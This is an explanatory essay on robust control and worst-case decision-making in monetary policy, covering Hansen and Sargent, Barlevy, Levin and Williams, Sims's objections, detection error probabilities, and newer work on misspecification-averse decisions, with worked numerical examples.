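Hansen and Sargent study a small model by the economist Laurence Ball, in which the central bank wants to keep both inflation and output steady. Under the rule that is best if the model is correct, most of the remaining variation is in slow movements that last for years. The model treats each shock as independent of the last, so the most harmful error is one in which shocks persist. To guard against this, the bank moves interest rates more aggressively. These robust rules do somewhat worse than the ordinary one if Ball's model is exactly right, but better if the errors the bank fears are real.

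A simpler calculation shows why persistence matters. Suppose the pressure on inflation in each period is ρ times the previous period's pressure plus a new shock with variance 1. The bank offsets a share a of the previous period's pressure, and knows only that ρ is between 0.5 and 0.9. If it chooses the midpoint, a = 0.7, its error adds 0.05 to the average squared miss when ρ is 0.5, but 0.21 when ρ is 0.9, because persistent pressure builds up to larger values. Raising a to 0.77 makes both figures about 0.09, so this is the robust choice. Barlevy points out that a Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the range would also choose a value above the midpoint. The stronger reaction therefore does not require pessimism, because it comes from the harm that persistent shocks do.

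A second reason is that the bank may not know how much output it must give up to lower inflation. Suppose a shock raises inflation by 1 point, and the bank's best guess is that output falls by a point for each point of inflation it removes. If it puts equal weight on the squared deviations of inflation and output from their targets, it removes half of the shock. If output could fall by as much as 2 points for each point of inflation removed, the robust policy is to remove only a fifth. This policy protects output more at the expense of controlling inflation, so whether it counts as "aggressive" depends on which target is considered.

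Robust policy can also mean smaller changes in the interest rate. Barlevy returns to the original problem with a single target, but assumes the bank knows only a range for k, the effect of a one-point rise in the rate. The bank then minimises the largest expected loss possible within that range.

| Range for the effect k | Robust rise in the rate | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.1 | 1.25g | 0.14g² |
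| 0.5 to 1.5 | g | 0.25g² |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.67g | 0.44g² |
| 0.01 to 1.99 | g | 0.98g² |
| −0.01 to 2.01 | 0 | g² |

When every value in the range is positive, the bank divides the gap by the midpoint of the range. It therefore does less than its model recommends if it mainly fears that policy is more powerful than the model estimates, more if it mainly fears that policy is weaker, and the same if the two fears balance. If the range includes zero, the bank does nothing.

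The last two rows show a drawback of the method. Their ranges and worst-case losses are nearly identical, but the bank goes from a full response to none. If the true effect is 1, the full response removes the whole gap, while inaction leaves it unchanged. Barlevy concedes that making large policy changes for tiny worst-case gains has "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect".

### Rules tested in rival models

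An adversary who starts from one model and is penalized for every departure will usually stay close to it, but economists often disagree by much more. *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (Levin and Williams, 2003) therefore tests rules for setting interest rates in three quite different models of the US economy. In the first, people look ahead, and inflation and output have no momentum. In the second, people look only at the past, and inflation changes slowly. The third combines forward-looking behaviour with considerable momentum.

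Rules built to be robust around one of these models could fail badly in another. Some of the rules designed for the forward-looking model are "super-inertial", meaning that they give the old interest rate a weight above one when setting the new one. They work in that model because people expect a rate rise to be followed by more and cut their spending at once. In the backward-looking model, a rate change has no immediate effect on output or inflation, and its peak effect comes only after several years. If a rule multiplied the rate's deviation by 1.3 each quarter and nothing else changed, a one-point rise would become about eight points in two years. Levin and Williams found that such rules make the backward-looking economy unstable and usually perform very poorly in the third model too.

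Simple rules, which set the rate from its own previous value, current inflation and the output gap (the difference between actual and sustainable output), did better. Levin and Williams looked for the rule with the lowest average loss over the three models and the rule with the lowest maximum loss. Rules that moderately smoothed changes in the rate did very well in all three models, provided the bank cared about both output and inflation. If it cared only about inflation, no simple rule did well in all three.

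They explain the result by fault tolerance, their term for how slowly losses rise as policy moves away from the best rule for a given model. In the forward-looking model, a super-inertial rule is best, but moderate smoothing raises losses only slightly. In the backward-looking model, too much smoothing raises losses much more. A good compromise therefore lies closer to the best rule for the less tolerant model.

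An earlier test was too encouraging. In *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, Levin, Wieland and Williams found that simple rules which adjust the previous interest rate, without letting it decay, came close to the best possible performance in four models. More complicated rules tuned to one model typically did poorly in the others. But the economist Thomas Sargent suggested that the four models might be similar, and the same simple rules turned out to cause instability in the backward-looking model. The 2003 test used more varied models, but a rule that passes it can still fail in a model it did not include.

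### Objections to planning for the worst case

Lars Svensson, an economist quoted by Barlevy, objects that robust control can let a very unlikely possibility determine the decision, which is also the Bayesian objection to minimax regret. Barlevy replies, much as Manski does, that the method is for people who cannot assign probabilities. He adds that the policy that is best in the worst case is often nearly the best in similar cases. This second reply is less convincing where policy changes abruptly, as in the last two rows of the table.

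Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, makes two further objections. One is that worst-case reasoning violates the *sure-thing principle*, under which someone who would prefer A to B whether or not an event happens should also prefer A before knowing. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who judges bets by their worst-case chances prefers a bet on red (one in three) to a bet on black (possibly zero). The same person prefers a bet on "black or yellow" (two in three) to one on "red or yellow" (as low as one in three). The second pair of bets only adds yellow to each bet in the first, so the preference should stay the same, but it reverses. Sims notes that such a person can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose money, and sees no reason to recommend this behavior to a central bank.

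Barlevy answers that obeying the sure-thing principle is a matter of taste. Many people violate it in experiments, and some stick to their choices after an explanation. A better answer for Hansen and Sargent's version is that it satisfies the principle. Ranking policies by θ ln Z gives the same order as ranking them by Z, which is an ordinary average under a single distribution, q. The bank therefore acts like a Bayesian who fully trusts the model but has a loss function of e^(loss/θ), and Bayesians satisfy the principle. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) cites a 2011 result by Tomasz Strzalecki that the principle singles out this criterion within a wider family. The objection does apply to banks that minimise the worst loss over a fixed set of models. With Hansen and Sargent's version, however, an observer could not tell from the bank's choices whether it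 distrusted its model or just disliked large losses more.

Sims raised a more damaging objection in 2001, complaining that the studies handled small uncertainties with great care and ignored large ones. They varied the coefficients of linear approximations to the economy but left out the fact that interest rates cannot fall far below zero, and the danger of a deflation that the central bank could no longer stop. They also assumed a particular long-run effect of average inflation on output, although nobody knows what that effect is. In 2008 the US central bank cut its rate almost to zero, and the limit on further cuts became the main problem of monetary policy.

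Sims uses Brainard's formula to show that economists can mishandle even the small uncertainties. Suppose the gap to be offset averages 5 points, with b = 1 and v = 0.25 as before. The formula lowers the usual response from 5 to 4. But economists often write their models in terms of deviations from normal. An economist who applied the formula only to the deviations would respond to an extra point of the gap with 0.8 instead of 1, but would miss the larger correction by leaving the usual response at 5.

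Sims still thinks worst-case calculations can usefully alert a central bank to beliefs it might find reasonable on reflection, as long as they do not replace an assessment of how likely each error is.

### How large an error to fear

A central bank that distrusts its model has to decide how far from the model the truth could be, and the robust policy depends heavily on the answer. In some other problems, the set of possibilities is given. Barlevy describes a hiker who is lost in a forest and knows only that a straight road passes exactly one mile away, in an unknown direction. Walking a mile out and then around the circle centered on the starting point finds the road within 7.28 miles, and the path with the shortest worst case takes about 6.40.

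Hansen and Sargent propose guarding only against errors that the available data could easily have failed to reveal. For each θ, they find the worst-case model and calculate how often a statistician with the same amount of data would choose wrongly between it and the bank's model. If the two models are identical, this *detection error probability* is 50%. For Ball's model with 147 observations, it is still 25% at θ = 25. Hansen and Sargent therefore consider it reasonable for the bank to guard against errors of that size.

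A simpler case shows how big such an error is. Suppose shocks are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the adversary adds a constant to each. With 147 observations, a detection error probability of 25% corresponds to a constant of 0.11, and the total divergence over the whole record is about 0.9. With 10,000 observations, the same probability corresponds to a constant of 0.013. The 25% is a convention, but it at least ties θ to a probability that people can discuss.

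The alternative is to fix the largest divergence allowed, called the radius, and let the adversary choose any distribution within it. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, warn that with a lot of data a fixed radius around a Bayesian's beliefs can give a "fake impression of robustness". This happens when the planner fits a straight line to the parabola. A radius of 2 lets the adversary move the estimated slope by two of its textbook standard errors, which is about 0.05 with 100 observations and 0.005 with 10,000. The decision looks more robust as the data grow, but the error from using a straight line stays the same. Divergence is also abstract, and few people have intuitions about it. Robert and Rousseau suggest setting limits on quantities that people understand, where possible.

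### Finding decisions that depend on the model

Watson and Holmes agree that choosing the radius "remains an open problem". A decision-maker can instead increase the radius from zero and see when the preferred action changes. If a tiny radius is enough to change it, the decision needs more thought.

For small distortions the variance of the loss shows most of what matters, because the criterion is then approximately

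expected loss + variance of the loss / (2θ).

Suppose policy A has an expected loss of 10 and a variance of 400, and policy B has an expected loss of 11 and a variance of 100. Policy A is better when θ is above 150, and policy B is better when θ is below 150.

Watson and Holmes also propose checks that need only a set of simulated outcomes. One is to compare the policies' average losses over the worst 50%, 20% or 5% of outcomes and note where the ranking changes. Another is to repeatedly give the simulated outcomes random weights and count how often each policy ranks best. This second test is milder because the weights are not chosen to increase the loss.

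The checks can favour different policies. In a made-up example about a vaccination programme, the existing policy had a slightly lower expected loss, but its loss was more variable. A very small radius was enough to make vaccination the better choice. With random weights, the existing policy was still better more often, even when the weights varied a great deal. A decision-maker who suspects that the model understates disasters should take the first result seriously, but one who thinks its errors could go either way has less reason to switch.

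In the second example, the schedule recommended under a model of breast cancer is to screen women every 15 months from age 59. A small radius was enough to change the starting age to 55. About 10% of the simulated women accounted for most of the expected loss, so the choice of schedule depends on how well the model describes those women.

### Several models and uncertain priors

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) considers a decision-maker who has several rival models and fears that all of them are wrong. The decision-maker surrounds a set of models that have some scientific basis with a "protective belt" of other distributions, which count for less the further they are from the nearest model in the set. When Kullback-Leibler divergence measures that distance, the criterion is the largest value of θ ln Z across the models. Suppose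 one model gives the loss of 100 a probability of 1% and another gives it 3%. At θ = 20 the values are 18 and 34, so the criterion is 34. Someone who trusted that one of the models was right, but didn't know which, would use the larger expected loss, which is 3.

The general form of the criterion can be derived from axioms about two kinds of preference. The first ranks one policy above another only if it is better under every model in the set, after allowing for error in each. The second ranks all policies, because the decision-maker must choose one, and it settles cautiously the cases the first leaves open. The axioms show that the criterion is coherent, but they do not determine the set of models or the value of θ.

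Two papers from 2026 reach conclusions that seem almost opposite to those of robust control. Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, considers an official who must approve or reject a drug for the whole United States after a trial held only in Pennsylvania. The official has no prior belief about the drug's effect and fears that Pennsylvanians may respond differently. In large samples, the best decision rule is the same as if the trial represented the country perfectly, however large the feared error. Andrews and colleagues similarly find that the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate is still best when the loss is squared error and the researcher trusts no particular part of the model. If the researcher trusts some parts, that estimate may need a correction.

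This is because the feared errors are as likely to point one way as the other and the losses are symmetric, so leaning in either direction would only increase the worst-case loss. The same symmetry explains why the robust bank responds in full when the effect of interest rates lies between 0.5 and 1.5. These results show which rule is best, but not how much harm it can do. For example, the official should go by the trial, but the drug may still fail in the rest of the country.

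### Interest rates the bank has never set

These methods for choosing θ cannot reveal an error that appears only under new conditions. Suppose a bank has always kept its rate between 2% and 8%, and its model predicts that each one-point cut raises output by half a percent. Suppose also that cutting the rate further once it reaches 1% actually has no effect. The model and the true relationship give the same predictions at every rate the bank has set, so their divergence on the record is zero, and the detection error probability is 50% however long the record is.

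Now the bank cuts its rate to zero and keeps it there for five years, and output is half a percent lower than predicted in every quarter. If quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 1%, the total divergence is 2.5, nearly three times what the 25% convention allowed in the example above. A penalty on divergence based on the bank's past would have led it to prepare for a much smaller error.

Events that the model rules out also have no effect on the criterion, however large the loss, because tilting multiplies probabilities and a probability of zero stays at zero. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues define divergences so that giving such an event any probability carries an infinite penalty. Suppose a deflationary spiral would cause a loss of 1,000, and θ is 20. If the model gives the spiral a chance of one in a million, the criterion is 724 and the adversary makes the spiral almost certain. A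 model without a lower limit on interest rates may give the spiral no chance, in which case it adds nothing to the criterion.

Hansen and Sargent treat errors of this kind separately from those that robust control is meant for. Like the airline that reserved no seats, a government can be wrong about policies it never tries and keep producing data that fit its model. Its critics cannot refute the model with historical data, because it fits the data as well as their own model does. They have to argue from theory or wait for an unprecedented event to show that the government's model is wrong.
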